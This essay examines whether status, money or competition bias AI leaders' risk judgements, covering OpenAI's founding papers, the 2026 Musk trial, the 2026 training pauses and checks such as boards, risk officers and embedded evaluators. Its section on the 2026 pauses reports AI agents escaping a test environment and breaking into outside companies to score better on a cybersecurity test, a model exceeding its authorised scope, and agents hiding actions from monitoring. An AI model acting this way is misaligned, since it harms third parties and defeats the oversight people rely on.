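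Brockman also tried to work out Musk's motives. Musk would not put his own fortune into OpenAI or give up on Mars, according to the notes. If Musk really believed that AGI would come first and change everything, Brockman wondered, "then why not?" Brockman was thinking about his own first billion, and the question is fair to ask of him and any other AI leader who warns of catastrophe.

### Virtue as an asset

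Both sides of this quarrel talked about the moral high ground as something useful. Musk said on a call in September 2017, according to notes that OpenAI published, that in moving away from a pure nonprofit they must tell the story properly and "not lose moral high ground". In January 2018, Brockman wrote in an email to Musk, "Our biggest tool is the moral high ground".

Brockman's email listed what OpenAI had to do to keep the moral high ground. The company had to try its best to remain a nonprofit, put more effort into safety, and refuse to destroy the world in a close race, because "It doesn't matter who wins if everyone dies". It also had to "be perceived" as a benefit to researchers and keep other laboratories honest by example.

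Wei Dai's essay predicts this mixture, in which a reputation for doing good is valuable in itself. Wanting the reputation does not make the aims insincere, and an organisation that needs to look careful has a reason to be careful. The trouble comes when it can look careful without being careful. Brockman had promised only to try, and OpenAI gave up the first item on the list 14 months later. OpenAI says it needed the money for computers, which is true, but Brockman already knew that when he wrote the email.

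The same email contains one of the papers' few forecasts about danger. Brockman wrote that "we uniquely are on trajectory to solving safety (at least in broad strokes)" within three years, or by January 2021. In May 2023, more than two years after that date, Altman signed a statement that AI might cause human extinction.

Self-persuasion could explain this forecast, since Brockman made it while asking Musk to support a major expansion and it flattered OpenAI in comparison with everyone else. Ordinary over-optimism could also explain it. In July 2017 Sutskever had predicted that robotics should be "completely solved" within three years, and that by the end of August OpenAI would completely solve the problem of images altered to fool an AI. Neither happened. The founders expected nearly everything to go faster than it did, not only safety. But all these errors made OpenAI more attractive to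 fund, and if they were ordinary mistakes, some should have made it less attractive.

Musk, by contrast, wrote on 31 January 2018 that OpenAI was on "a path of certain failure relative to Google". He had been proposing that it become part of Tesla, so his pessimism suited his plans just as the others' optimism suited theirs. In the same email he warned that he would publicly reduce his involvement if things did not improve, because he would not accept a situation in which people's perception of his influence and time "doesn't match the reality". In this case, concern for his reputation seems to have helped drive him out of a risky project rather than into one.

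Musk left the board the next month. In December he put OpenAI's chance of being relevant beside DeepMind and Google at "0%. Not 1%", unless it dramatically changed its resources and the way it worked. OpenAI found the resources, so the forecast was never tested. He compared OpenAI to Blue Origin, the rocket company of Amazon's founder Jeff Bezos. Musk thought status bias was a good explanation of other people's decisions, and he said Blue Origin was hopelessly behind SpaceX but "the ego of Bezos" kept Bezos from seeing it.

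### The dismissal of Altman

On 17 November 2023, OpenAI's board dismissed Altman, saying he had not been consistently candid with it. The directors who voted to dismiss him included Sutskever, the AI policy researcher Helen Toner and the technology entrepreneur Tasha McCauley. Almost all of OpenAI's staff threatened to leave, and Altman returned as chief executive within five days. Toner and McCauley left the board.

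Toner gave her reasons in a podcast interview in May 2024, saying that Altman had withheld information from the directors, misrepresented what was happening and in some cases lied. She said that they learned about the launch of ChatGPT from Twitter, that he had not told them he owned OpenAI's start-up investment fund, and that he had given them inaccurate information about the company's safety processes. She also said that he had lied to other directors to get her off the board after she published a paper he disliked. She and McCauley wrote in *The Economist* that senior employees had privately complained to the board about a culture of lying.

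Sutskever testified in a deposition in October 2025, before the trial. He confirmed sending fellow directors a 52-page memo that accused Altman of a consistent pattern of lying and of setting his executives against one another. Much of the memo's evidence came from Mira Murati, then the chief technology officer, and Sutskever had not checked some of it with the people involved. Within days of Altman's dismissal, Sutskever said he regretted his part in it and joined the staff in asking for Altman's return.

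Murati described her role differently in March 2024, telling staff that she had given her criticisms directly to Altman, had repeated them to directors only when asked, and had opposed the board's actions. Part of Sutskever's case came from Murati, but she did not draw the same conclusion, so counting four witnesses overstates how much they agree. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that witnesses at the 2026 trial again called Altman dishonest.

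Altman has said he should have handled the situation with more grace and care when he believed a director was harming OpenAI. A law firm hired by OpenAI reviewed his removal and reported in March 2024 that the board had lost trust in him, but that his conduct had not required the board to remove him. It found that the board had not acted out of concern about the safety of OpenAI's products or the pace of its work. OpenAI published only a summary of the report, so outsiders can't check how the firm weighed the evidence.

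The accusations mostly concern deception, as in the Bankman-Fried case. Even if they are true, a leader who deceives his board may know the risks well. Toner's point about safety processes matters more, because Martin, who had talked himself into a low estimate of the danger, needed other people to correct it, and directors with wrong information could not have done so. But neither Toner nor the others showed that Altman underestimated a particular danger because he wanted status.

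Altman's return is easier to explain by other motives. Employees were about to sell shares at a high valuation, Microsoft had offered them jobs, and many of them liked working for him. Money and competitive pressure would have pushed them towards signing the letter calling for his reinstatement even if he had been modest.

*The New Yorker* returned to the question of Altman's trustworthiness in a long 2026 profile. Such journalism adds most where it reproduces documents from the time. Interviews with people who had already fallen out with him add less, because some of the same witnesses appear in the podcast, the depositions and the profile, and treating these as separate sources counts those witnesses more than once.

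### The verdict of May 2026

After three weeks of testimony in Oakland, California, the nine jurors deliberated for only two hours, according to Fortune (2026). On 18 May 2026 they found unanimously that Musk had filed his claims too late. They did not decide whether OpenAI had betrayed its founding purpose.

The verdict form explains why. The jurors first had to decide whether the time limit had expired on the claim that OpenAI broke a charitable trust, and then whether it had expired on the claim that the defendants had unjustly enriched themselves. Mondaq's *AI世纪诉讼未完待续*, a legal commentary in Chinese, explains that because they answered yes to both, they were instructed to skip the remaining questions. The jury was also advisory, so the decision belonged to the judge, Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers, who accepted its finding and dismissed the claims.

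Musk called the result a "calendar technicality" and said, correctly, that the judge and jury had never ruled on the merits, in a remark quoted by The American Bazaar. He also wrote that nobody following the case could doubt that Altman and Brockman had enriched themselves "by stealing a charity". The verdict supports neither that claim nor its opposite. The jurors did not have to decide whether to believe OpenAI's lawyers, who, according to The Decoder (2026), had argued that Musk's donations came with no conditions and that the company had to restructure to compete with Google DeepMind.

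Musk immediately said he would appeal. Because other parts of the lawsuit were unfinished, he first needed a separate final judgment on the claims he had lost, and he asked for one on 19 May. Mondaq reported after 10 August that the judge had not granted it and that Musk had not yet filed a notice of appeal. His company xAI did give notice of an appeal against OpenAI in July, but Blumberg explains in *OpenAI's feud with Musk's xAI carries on* that this was in a separate case about trade secrets.

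Musk's antitrust claims and OpenAI's counterclaims that he has harassed the company are still pending. In July, Gonzalez Rogers appointed a retired judge to mediate, as NDTV Profit's *Musk-Altman Judge Sends OpenAI Battle To Mediator* reports. The mediation is confidential, and if it succeeds, there may be no second trial to make more of the founders' papers public.

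## What AI leaders say and what they have given up

The trial made public private records from OpenAI's early years, but outsiders have no such records for most of what AI leaders have decided since then. They have to rely on the leaders' public statements and conduct. A vain leader, a greedy one and a sincere one can all easily make the same statement. Giving up revenue, a lead or control is harder to fake, but it shows only that the leader wanted something else more, which could be safety, a better reputation or a smoother share sale.

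### Musk and the 2023 pause letter

In March 2023 Musk signed *Pause Giant AI Experiments*, an open letter from the Future of Life Institute, a charity concerned with catastrophic risks. The signatories called on every AI laboratory to stop training systems more powerful than OpenAI's GPT-4 for at least six months. Earlier that month Musk had registered a company in Nevada called X.AI, which he announced as xAI in July.

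Musk gave up nothing by signing the call for a six-month pause. xAI had no model yet, and the first one it released, in November 2023, was weaker than GPT-4 on xAI's own published tests. A pause would have stopped OpenAI from training stronger models while leaving Musk free to catch up.

At xAI's launch, Elon Musk said he would pause advanced AI if he could, but that this did not seem realistic, so he would try to build it well. By this account, he joined the race after failing to stop it. But he registered the company before anyone had had a chance to refuse the pause. Self-interest, whether in money or status, fits that order of events better, though registering a company costs little and he may only have been keeping an option open.

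Amodei did not sign. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), he says that a pause "made little sense" in 2023 because nobody would have known what to do with the time. He compares studying the dangers of the weak models of that time to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. The technical argument is reasonable, and it also suited his company, which was trying to catch up with OpenAI.

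### Anthropic's reason for existing

*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) explains why Amodei builds a technology he fears. He trained as a biologist and began working on AI in 2014 because he thought it would speed up medicine, then came to see its dangers. He thinks the size of the risk depends on the builders' choices, unlike the fixed odds of a dice roll, so a careful company can reduce it in its rivals' models as well as its own.

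Amodei calls the mechanism a "Race to the Top". Anthropic becomes known for some responsible practice, and people join because of it. He asks each recruit to give that reason to the companies they turned down, and he says those companies then take much more interest in the practice.

This is the right kind of claim for someone who wants to do good, because it compares the world with Anthropic to the world without it. But Amodei's objection to the dice also resembles the answers of Zur Shapira's executives, who denied that they were gambling. Amodei is right that care affects the danger. He still has to estimate how much his own company's care will reduce it, and his case for carrying on depends on that estimate more than on any other.

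Amodei admits that being ahead speeds up the whole field, and he adds in a footnote that the Race to the Top works to some extent for a company that is not ahead. Zvi Mowshowitz, a writer who follows the AI companies closely, replies in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that if a company can set a good example from second place, setting one is a poor reason to race for first. He also worries about the recruits' testimony, since people who want a job at Anthropic have a reason to praise whatever Anthropic is proud of.

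Anthropic's conduct in early 2026 is harder to reconcile with its founding story. In January, Amodei wrote in a 38-page essay that "we are considerably closer to real danger in 2026 than we were in 2023" (SiliconANGLE, 2026). In February, the company rewrote its safety policy and dropped a pledge to pause development if its safeguards were inadequate. Under the new policy, it would pause only if it had a significant lead over its competitors, according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026).

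If Amodei had Martin's fault, his estimate of the danger should have fallen as the pledge became inconvenient, but his public estimate rose. Competitive pressure would explain why a company that sees more danger promises less, and the condition about a lead is more or less the replacement argument written as policy. A financial motive would also explain the weaker pledge. In the January essay, Amodei called the trillions of dollars at stake the "trap", although Quartz read the essay partly as an attempt to position his company.

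In November, Amodei wrote that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that AI could not be built safely. Mowshowitz saw no explanation of how Amodei would know this. The old pledge depended on whether the safeguards were adequate, which outsiders could argue about, but the new one depends on what the company's leaders believe, which motivated reasoning would affect.

### Meta's hiring contest

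In June 2025 Altman said on a podcast that Meta had been offering his staff signing bonuses of $100 million. Meta's chief technology officer, Andrew Bosworth, told employees that Altman was exaggerating and that only a few very senior people could get packages of that size. Meta hired several prominent OpenAI researchers that summer, including Shengjia Zhao, who became chief scientist of its new superintelligence laboratory.

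Zuckerberg said he wanted to give everybody a "personal superintelligence". When asked about the cost that September, he said that wasting a couple of hundred billion dollars would be very unfortunate, but that being too slow was the greater risk. He meant the risk that Meta would miss out, not a danger to other people.

Zuckerberg controls a majority of Meta's votes, so shareholders can't dismiss him. Meta's spending is therefore better evidence of what he wants than it would be if he were a hired manager, who might spend this much because he feared shareholders would dismiss him. Zuckerberg clearly wants very much not to come second. We can't tell from the contest whether that wish changed his view of the danger, because he had never rated the danger as highly as Altman or Amodei did.

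### The pauses of 2026

On 21 July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its AI agents had escaped a locked test environment and broken into at least two outside companies, including the software platform Hugging Face, to get a better score on a cybersecurity test. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reports that Altman called it the first security breach he had felt "viscerally" and said it had forced OpenAI to pause training. By 18 August the company had also moved resources towards safety, according to *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026).

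Other steps followed, at OpenAI and at Anthropic.

| Step | Length | Stated reason |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI pauses training, August | Two weeks for training meant for release; its largest planned run waited until 28 August | The break-in at Hugging Face |
| Anthropic pauses its riskier training environments, August | Several weeks | Break-ins by its own models during tests |
| OpenAI pauses training of its most capable models, September | 11 days | A research model had gained limited internet access |
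| OpenAI shelves the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra | Open-ended | In internal tests the model did not reliably stay within its authorised scope |
| Anthropic delays training its next large model, November | At least six weeks | To improve security and alignment |

(The dates of the August pauses come from OpenAI's *Path to Astra* and Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, both from 2026. Reuters passed on The Wall Street Journal's report about GPT-6.1 Astra.)

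During its September pause, OpenAI had teams of agents try to break out of its own systems, and they found previously unknown software flaws that let them reach the live internet, according to a company statement in The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. In a pilot review earlier that year, outside evaluators had found a way for agents to hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring. OpenAI said it had patched the flaws affecting its production safeguards, but the evaluators had not verified the repairs, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026).

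These steps are evidence against the crudest form of the status explanation, in which a leader never lets anything slow him down, and against the claim that competition makes every pause impossible. But four of the five followed an incident or a failed test. Nearly any executive would stop and make repairs after agents had broken into other companies, whatever his motives.

Anthropic's delay is the exception. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Amodei as saying that no incident or suspected incident prompted the delay. He calls six weeks "very substantial" in a race where American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. If Anthropic were three months ahead, the delay would use up nearly half its lead.

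UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026) reports that the company also moved dozens of engineers from improving its models to safety and security, and that more than 100 other employees would follow. But smaller research runs continued and would make up some of the lost time. Anthropic also released two new models on 9 November.

Critics say nobody outside Anthropic can check the delay. techtrenches.dev's *Same Song, New Ticker* points out that only Anthropic knew the original start date, and that only Anthropic will decide when its security is good enough. It still accepts that some delay took place, because the company first disclosed it in the prospectus for its share offering, where a false statement would be a legal risk.

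That blog also quotes an October post on X in which Amodei wrote that Anthropic had held back its Mythos model from February to June, and had probably given up "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead". This may have been the larger sacrifice, because Mythos was finished and customers would have paid for it. The hold began in the same month that Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause. Loosening the company's promises while restraining its actions fits a leader who wants to be careful but doesn't want anybody to hold him to it. It also fits one who thinks fixed rules become outdated quickly in a fast-moving field.

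### The employees' letter and Amodei's proposal

A week after OpenAI's disclosure, employees of the leading laboratories published a joint statement, *Pacing the Frontier*, asking the US government to support an international effort to develop "the technical and governance tools needed to deliberately pace" automated AI development. More than 1,200 people had signed by the next day (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*), and Willison (2026) later gave the total as 1,324. SmarterX lists Amodei, Sutskever, Zhao, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki and the DeepMind co-founder Shane Legg among the signers.

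The signatories asked for the means to slow down but did not ask anyone to do so yet. Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* reproduces OpenAI's statement of support, which places the need "at some point in the future". Signing therefore required little sacrifice. It was also safer than giving a warning on one's own, which Caviola and colleagues found people were most reluctant to do.

The letter is still useful evidence, because an ordinary engineer at a frontier lab has much of a founder's financial interest but hardly any of the fame. If status alone made leaders discount the danger, their staff should be more worried than the leaders are. In July, members of both groups signed the same sentence. But the signatories were self-selected, and many of their colleagues did not sign.

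Amodei went further on 12 September, when he called for AI companies to improve their models more slowly. His reasons were that AI had begun to speed up its own development and that the agents at Hugging Face had behaved like a "fanatically devoted collective". He feared that in 6 to 12 months a similar swarm could take over the whole internet. In CBS News' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says "exponential" growth of AI* (2026), he said he had not appreciated how fast AI would progress, which is evidence that his earlier confidence was an ordinary mistake.

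Anthropic took only the first of his three proposed steps on its own, which was to give outside evaluators lasting access to the company. The second needed agreement among companies in democratic countries, and the third needed an international agreement. Gibson (2026) reported in *AI leaders join call for a slowdown in new developments* that other leaders had backed the call within days. Altman promised to match Anthropic's commitment on evaluators. Mowshowitz called the promise excellent but wrote in December that neither company was giving the full access it had announced.

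Zuckerberg disagreed. He implied that the industry did not need a general slowdown, and said that Meta had delayed one of its Muse models over safety and security concerns, according to ETV Bharat's *Zuckerberg Says Meta Delayed Muse AI Launch Over Safety Concerns* (2026). He may want to keep his freedom while he catches up. He could equally share the dislike of regulation that Broockman and colleagues found among technology entrepreneurs, so his position reveals little about him in particular.

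Amodei's timing raises the same suspicion as Musk's did in 2023, because a company that has fallen behind gains from a general slowdown. OpenAI had announced its powerful Astra model earlier that month, and Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, judged that Anthropic was having a rough quarter compared with OpenAI. But Musk made no commitment of his own in 2023, while Amodei committed Anthropic to a first step that required a sacrifice and later delayed its next model. He had also signed the July letter before Astra came out.

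### Other reasons to hold back

Fear of lawsuits would have led OpenAI to much the same decisions as concern for safety. It has told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents, and any of them might sue. Its repairs concerned internet access, monitoring and containment, where failures are most likely to hurt an identifiable outsider. Fear of disgrace would have had the same effect, since the break-ins were quick, public and clearly OpenAI's responsibility. Nobody has yet seen a leader give up as much over a danger that is remote and shared.

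Anthropic's share offering complicates its case further. The company was seeking a valuation of $1.4 trillion, according to ABC News' *What to know before Anthropic goes public* (2026), and raised $81.3 billion when it listed on 19 November. Eleven days later, Amodei published his second essay, and the shares rose about 7% that morning. Index funds had to buy the stock the same day, so nobody can say how much of the rise was due to the essay.

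EconoTimes' *Anthropic Says Model-Theft Safeguards Delayed Frontier Training by More Than a Month* (2026) reported that in October Anthropic listed the delay among its risks and warned that safety measures might slow its progress against competitors and affect its revenue. A company using restraint to attract investors would presumably have boasted of it before the sale. Mowshowitz thought the prospectus played down how much the company was willing to give up for safety. The public then heard the same delay described as evidence that the company was principled. This fits a company tailoring its account to each audience better than it fits one inventing the delay for either.

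According to Mowshowitz, Anthropic also told investors that its core plan was "closing the loop", meaning using AI to improve AI, and that it would lose to its rivals otherwise. Yet in November Amodei asked for a law that would make every frontier lab wait 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable new model to develop its successor. Anthropic had adopted its own 14-day wait, less than a quarter of the proposed minimum. A leader under competitive pressure would do the same, accepting a short wait alone and asking for a law that imposes a longer one on every lab.

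*Dario Amodei's AI Cartel*, in The American Conservative, gives a less generous reading, arguing that costly rules would favor a rich, established company and stifle newcomers. That is a fair concern about any rule an incumbent proposes. But Amodei also takes two positions that do not protect Anthropic. He opposes blocking states from passing stricter laws, and he wants AI companies to remain liable for harm even when they comply with the rules, though Anthropic is large enough to be worth suing.

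Pressure from shareholders is a weaker excuse at Anthropic than at most listed companies. A single share, held through a company owned by its seven founders, carries 50.1% of the votes on most matters, according to International Business Times' *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns of Uninsurable Catastrophic AI Incident*. The founders can therefore act against investors' wishes on most matters, although customers and staff may still leave. No leader in any of these episodes handed control, or much credit, to a rival he thought more careful, though that would have been the most telling sacrifice.

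The wish for praise is the hardest motive to rule out. On 30 November, a few hours after Amodei's essay appeared, Altman and Brockman published their own proposal for limits on how far AI may surpass people. They did not improvise all of it in reply, though the timing may look like a scramble for the moral high ground, which Brockman had called OpenAI's biggest tool in 2018. According to Diario TI's *OpenAI propone limitar cuánto puede superar la IA a las personas*, Pachocki had already presented one part, the measure they wanted to use for capability thresholds, on 22 November. The same report notes that they named no first limit, nobody to verify it and no penalty for a company that ignored it.

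If leaders now win admiration by holding back, status-seeking could make them safer. But restraint would then no longer count against the status explanation, which would again risk fitting any behavior. One way to avoid this problem is to look at restraint that earns no praise. If leaders want praise, we would expect them to announce a pause at once and end it quietly. OpenAI made its September pause public within days, resumed training on 1 October and said so on 23 October. This is only weak evidence for the status explanation, because the company had also found flaws in other people's software and had good reason to keep quiet until they were fixed.

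All these sacrifices are small compared with what the leaders say is needed. Amodei wrote in September that slowing down might give "an extra year or two" to make AI much safer. Anthropic's six-week delay is 6% to 12% of that. He has said the company will extend the delay if it is not satisfied with its security by January. An extension that let a competitor overtake Anthropic would be his most informative choice so far.

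### What leaders say about themselves

AI leaders and scientists seldom say they seek status, but some admit to motives that have little to do with the public good. Geoffrey Hinton, whose work on neural networks underlies modern AI, told *The New Yorker* in 2015 that he could give the usual arguments for his research, but "the truth is that the prospect of discovery is too sweet". In 2023, after leaving Google so that he could speak freely about the dangers of AI, he told *The New York Times* that he consoled himself with the normal excuse that somebody else would have done the work if he hadn't.

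Hinton thus relied on the replacement argument himself and later called it an excuse. His first remark matches the curiosity that Rotblat found among his colleagues at Los Alamos. Curiosity is not among the five explanations, and it could bias a scientist's judgement as easily as vanity. Unlike a status-seeker, though, a curious scientist should usually be content to read about a rival's discovery.

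Hassabis has expressed regret about the pace of AI development. In 2025 he told *The Guardian* that if he had had his way, AI would have stayed in the laboratory for longer and been used for more work like AlphaFold, his company's system for predicting the shapes of proteins. This puts the blame on competition, and Google's hurried response to ChatGPT supports his account. It is also a convenient belief for the head of a frontier lab, since it makes others responsible for the race.

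Amodei gives a personal reason for hurrying. His father died of a disease that became curable a few years later, and Amodei himself survived an early cancer that medicine could not have treated fifty years ago. Experiences like these could lead an honest person with no wish for glory to give too much weight to AI's benefits. Amodei mentioned them in the essay in which he asked the industry to slow down, so they have not stopped him from changing his mind.

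Altman's stated reasons have changed the most. In a 2023 essay, he, Brockman and Sutskever argued that trying to stop superintelligence would itself be risky and difficult (covered in The Decoder's *OpenAI bosses share some thoughts on how to control a superintelligence*). OpenAI now says it would rather never build superintelligence than surrender humanity's control of the future. In a post printed in NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026), Altman wrote that limits were "not a natural position for me to be excited about", and that he loved technology but loved people more. The new position is more cautious, but the company is still building. Under the test set out at the start, changing the reasons for an unchanged decision counts against sincere and well-reasoned belief. However, the summer's break-ins were new information, and a sincere person would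 have responded to them too.

He is also wary of would-be heroes. He has said that some people are so frightened of AI that they "feel a need to protect the world" and would trade away a lot of liberty for safety. SiliconANGLE took this as a thinly veiled reference to Amodei. Musk had likewise seen ego in Bezos. These leaders find the hero explanation persuasive when it concerns a competitor. Their view supports the explanation only if they judge each other better than they judge themselves.

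Altman's finances are better evidence of his motives than his words. In May 2023 he told US senators that he held no equity in OpenAI, yet he was pushing ahead as hard as anyone, which counts against money as the explanation. But he was already rich, and *The Wall Street Journal* reported in 2024 that companies he had invested in did business with OpenAI, so this evidence is inconclusive.

### People with and without a stake

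Public estimates suggest that leaders of frontier labs see more danger in AI than other experts do, the opposite of what we would expect if a stake in AI made people discount its dangers. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace et al., 2024) asked 2,778 published AI researchers about the chance that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent loss of control. The median answer was 5% or 10%, depending on the wording. Amodei said in September 2025 that there was a 25% chance of things going "really, really badly". Hinton, who no longer works for an AI company, has said 10% to 20%.

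The questions differ, and "really badly" covers more than extinction. Founders of companies meant to make AI safe were also unusually worried to begin with, so comparing them with the average researcher hides any bias they have since acquired from their position. Most importantly, the figures concern AI in general, whereas a would-be hero would make an exception only for their own laboratory, and survey respondents did not have to say which laboratory they meant. Grace and colleagues also did not separate respondents who owned shares in a frontier lab from those who did not.

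Disagreement among people who share Amodei's fears is more revealing. Eli Lifland works at the AI Futures Project, a small forecasting group that sells no AI. In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026), he and his colleagues welcome Amodei's essay but want companies to pause AI research as soon as possible while governments negotiate an international slowdown. They think that it would take many years to make the risk very small, and that a year or two will not be enough to learn how to align superintelligent AI with confidence.

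Both sides accept that the danger is grave and that more time would help, but they differ over how much. Amodei's shorter estimate would let Anthropic keep building, which is what we would expect if he were biased. But Lifland's group has made its name by warning about fast and dangerous AI, and it would lose standing if the problem turned out to be easy. The two have read much of the same research, but neither has yet published a calculation that would explain the gap between their estimates.

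## Checks on a leader's judgement, and whether they work

Outsiders can want a check on Amodei's estimate without knowing why he and Lifland disagree. A second opinion can correct an estimate that is too low, as Martin's was, whether vanity, greed or an honest mistake lowered it. Ruth's estimate was already right, so she needs someone with the power to stop her. Neither remedy does much about competitive pressure unless rivals face the same check.

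### Habits a leader can adopt alone

The easiest check is for individuals to keep asking themselves and others which risks they may be overlooking or playing down, as Wei Dai recommends in *Managing risks while trying to do good*. He tried this on his own writing in a comment below the essay. One risk he listed was that he might raise an idea first and then develop it more slowly than somebody else would have, and he admitted that he had no plan for dealing with it.

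Lord, Lepper and Preston tested a similar habit in *Considering the Opposite* (1984). They gave students with firm views on the death penalty two studies to judge, one suggesting that it deters murder and one suggesting that it doesn't. Students told to be as objective as possible favoured the study they agreed with about as much as students given no such instruction. The bias largely disappeared among students told to ask themselves whether they would have judged a study the same way if its results had been the opposite. The head of an AI company could ask the same question about a reassuring safety test.

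Longer lists can backfire. Sanna, Schwarz and Stocker (2002) found that people who were asked to list ten ways a past event could have turned out differently became more convinced that it had been inevitable, apparently because they found it hard to think of ten. A leader who tries to list twenty ways his system could fail, but can think of only six, may likewise overestimate how safe it is.

Training may help outside the laboratory too. Sellier, Scopelliti and Morewedge (2019) gave 290 graduate students a single training session on the tendency to look for confirming evidence. Some were trained before an unannounced business exercise modelled on the decision to launch the space shuttle *Challenger*, and others after it. Those trained beforehand were less likely to choose the inferior option that confirmed their first hypothesis. But the students had no money or reputation at stake, and a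 leader who wants to launch can ignore the training without anyone knowing.

### Having to explain oneself

Accountability removes some of that discretion, since someone else asks the questions. In *Accounting for the Effects of Accountability* (1999), Lerner and Tetlock reviewed the experiments and concluded that only a specific kind of accountability reliably makes people more self-critical. People must know beforehand that they will have to justify themselves, as in Tetlock's simulated murder trial, and must not know what their audience thinks. The audience should be well informed, interested in accuracy, entitled to question them, and more concerned with how they reached the decision than with how it turned out.

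Each condition removes an easy way to avoid careful judgement. People who know what an audience thinks tend to move towards its view, and people who have already committed themselves look for ways to defend what they did. Judging people by results can make them more defensive. Simonson and Staw (1992) had students put a company's marketing money into one product and then told them the product had done badly. Students who expected to be judged on the quality of their decision-making then put less additional money into it than those who expected to be judged on the outcome.

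AI leaders constantly explain themselves, but mostly to investors, employees and admirers whose hopes they know well. Going by Lerner and Tetlock's conditions, this should make them better at pleasing an audience but not more accurate. Martin would gain more from telling reviewers whose views he doesn't know, in advance, which test results would make him stop. They would become less useful over the years as he learned what satisfies them.

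### Risk officers

Wei Dai also proposes jobs devoted to managing risk, within an organisation or across a movement, and social rewards for people who take risks seriously. He warns that outsiders know too little to reward the right people, so organisations may put on "risk management theaters". He would therefore start with failures anyone can see, such as having no up-to-date list of important risks or avoiding questions about them.

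Many banks had risk officers before the 2008 financial crisis, and the results suggest that the officer's power matters more than the title. Ellul and Yerramilli (2013) rated American banks on the strength and independence of their risk management, partly by comparing the chief risk officer's pay with the chief executive's. Banks that rated highly before the crisis had fewer bad loans during it. Aebi, Sabato and Schmid (2012) found that banks did better in the crisis if the risk officer reported to the board rather than to the chief executive. Cautious banks may have been more willing to give a risk officer power, so neither study proves that the officer caused the better results.

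Appointing a chief risk officer may even have done harm. Pernell, Jung and Dobbin (2017), in *The Hazards of Expert Control*, found that large American banks increased their holdings of risky new derivatives after appointing one. They suggest that other managers became less vigilant because they saw risk as somebody else's job, a form of moral licensing. Lehman Brothers moved its chief risk officer, Madelyn Antoncic, out of the post in 2007, a year before it collapsed. An AI company could likewise hire a distinguished head of safety, take more risks as a result, and replace her when she objects.

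### Boards and trusts

Unlike a risk officer, a board can dismiss a chief executive. Banerjee, Humphery-Jenner and Nanda (2015) studied American reforms of the early 2000s that required listed companies to have more independent directors. After the reforms, overconfident chief executives invested less, took less risk and got better results, relative to other chief executives. The reforms followed a stock market crash and several corporate scandals, which might have made the most confident executives more cautious anyway. Still, the result is consistent with Malmendier and Tate's finding that award-winning executives did no damage where shareholders had strong rights.

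Ordinary directors answer to shareholders, who may profit from risks that fall on other people. Anthropic set up its Long-Term Benefit Trust to address this problem. As the company described it in 2023, five trustees with no financial stake in Anthropic hold a special class of stock that lets them elect and remove some of the directors, rising over time to a majority of the board. The trustees serve one-year terms and choose their own successors after consulting the company. They can't order Dario Amodei, the chief executive, to stop a training run, but the directors they choose could replace him.

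Anthropic also said that a large enough supermajority of shareholders could change the trust arrangement without the trustees' consent. In 2024 the AI safety writer Zach Stein-Perlman complained that the company had not said how large, so outsiders could not tell how much power the trustees had. If the founders' narrow majority of the votes counts towards the supermajority, the people the trust is meant to check already hold much of the vote they would need to change it.

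Formal power may not be enough to check a leader. OpenAI's board had the authority to dismiss Altman in 2023, but he returned because the staff threatened to leave. Trustees who wanted to overrule a popular founder would also need to persuade the employees.

### Outside evaluators

A chief executive does not employ outside evaluators and can't promote them. In September 2026, Amodei promised to embed such evaluators at Anthropic, and Altman promised to give them "employee-like access" at OpenAI. Within a week, more than 100 researchers had signed the AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), which asked for editorial control, access equal to that of senior staff, unfiltered contact with the company's board, and protection from retaliation, including funding that would continue after an unflattering report.

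The companies were slower to agree to this in private. Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* cites two unnamed people who said that on 5 October both companies were still seeking strict control over publication. Anthropic replied that this did not describe all of its discussions, and OpenAI said it wasn't seeking to approve whole reports. Ten days later Anthropic announced better terms for METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, according to Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. OpenAI named four assessors, including METR, on 16 November. The table gives some of the terms at each company.

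| Evaluator | Access | What the company controls |
|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Six staff with company computers, offices and internal tools, but no customer data, legally privileged material or model architecture | Narrow redactions, which METR may criticise in public; no veto |
| SecureBio at Anthropic | One chapter of a risk report, on chemical and biological weapons | Approval before publication |
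| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Six staff for four months, with selected models and training records | Which employees they may speak to freely; redactions; confirmation of anything they learn only from staff |
| Transluce at OpenAI | Six weeks with a handful of models and selected tests | Approval of Transluce's staff; redactions; no published results on unreleased models |

OpenAI's terms fall short of Altman's promise. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* states that the group does not have access comparable to an employee's but hopes for more in 2027. In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), the safety researcher Sydney Von Arx says that none of the assessors can read the company's internal messages, and that conversations with employees "help you find your blind spots". OpenAI told NPR that no standards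 for such work exist yet and that it expects to deepen its relationships with the assessors. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomed the programme because nobody had forced OpenAI to start one, but still considered it a retreat from Altman's promise.

Under Transluce's terms, a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board will receive the assessors' findings without redactions. This may matter more than the restrictions on what Transluce can publish, because the board can act on the findings, at least in principle, while the public can only criticise Altman.

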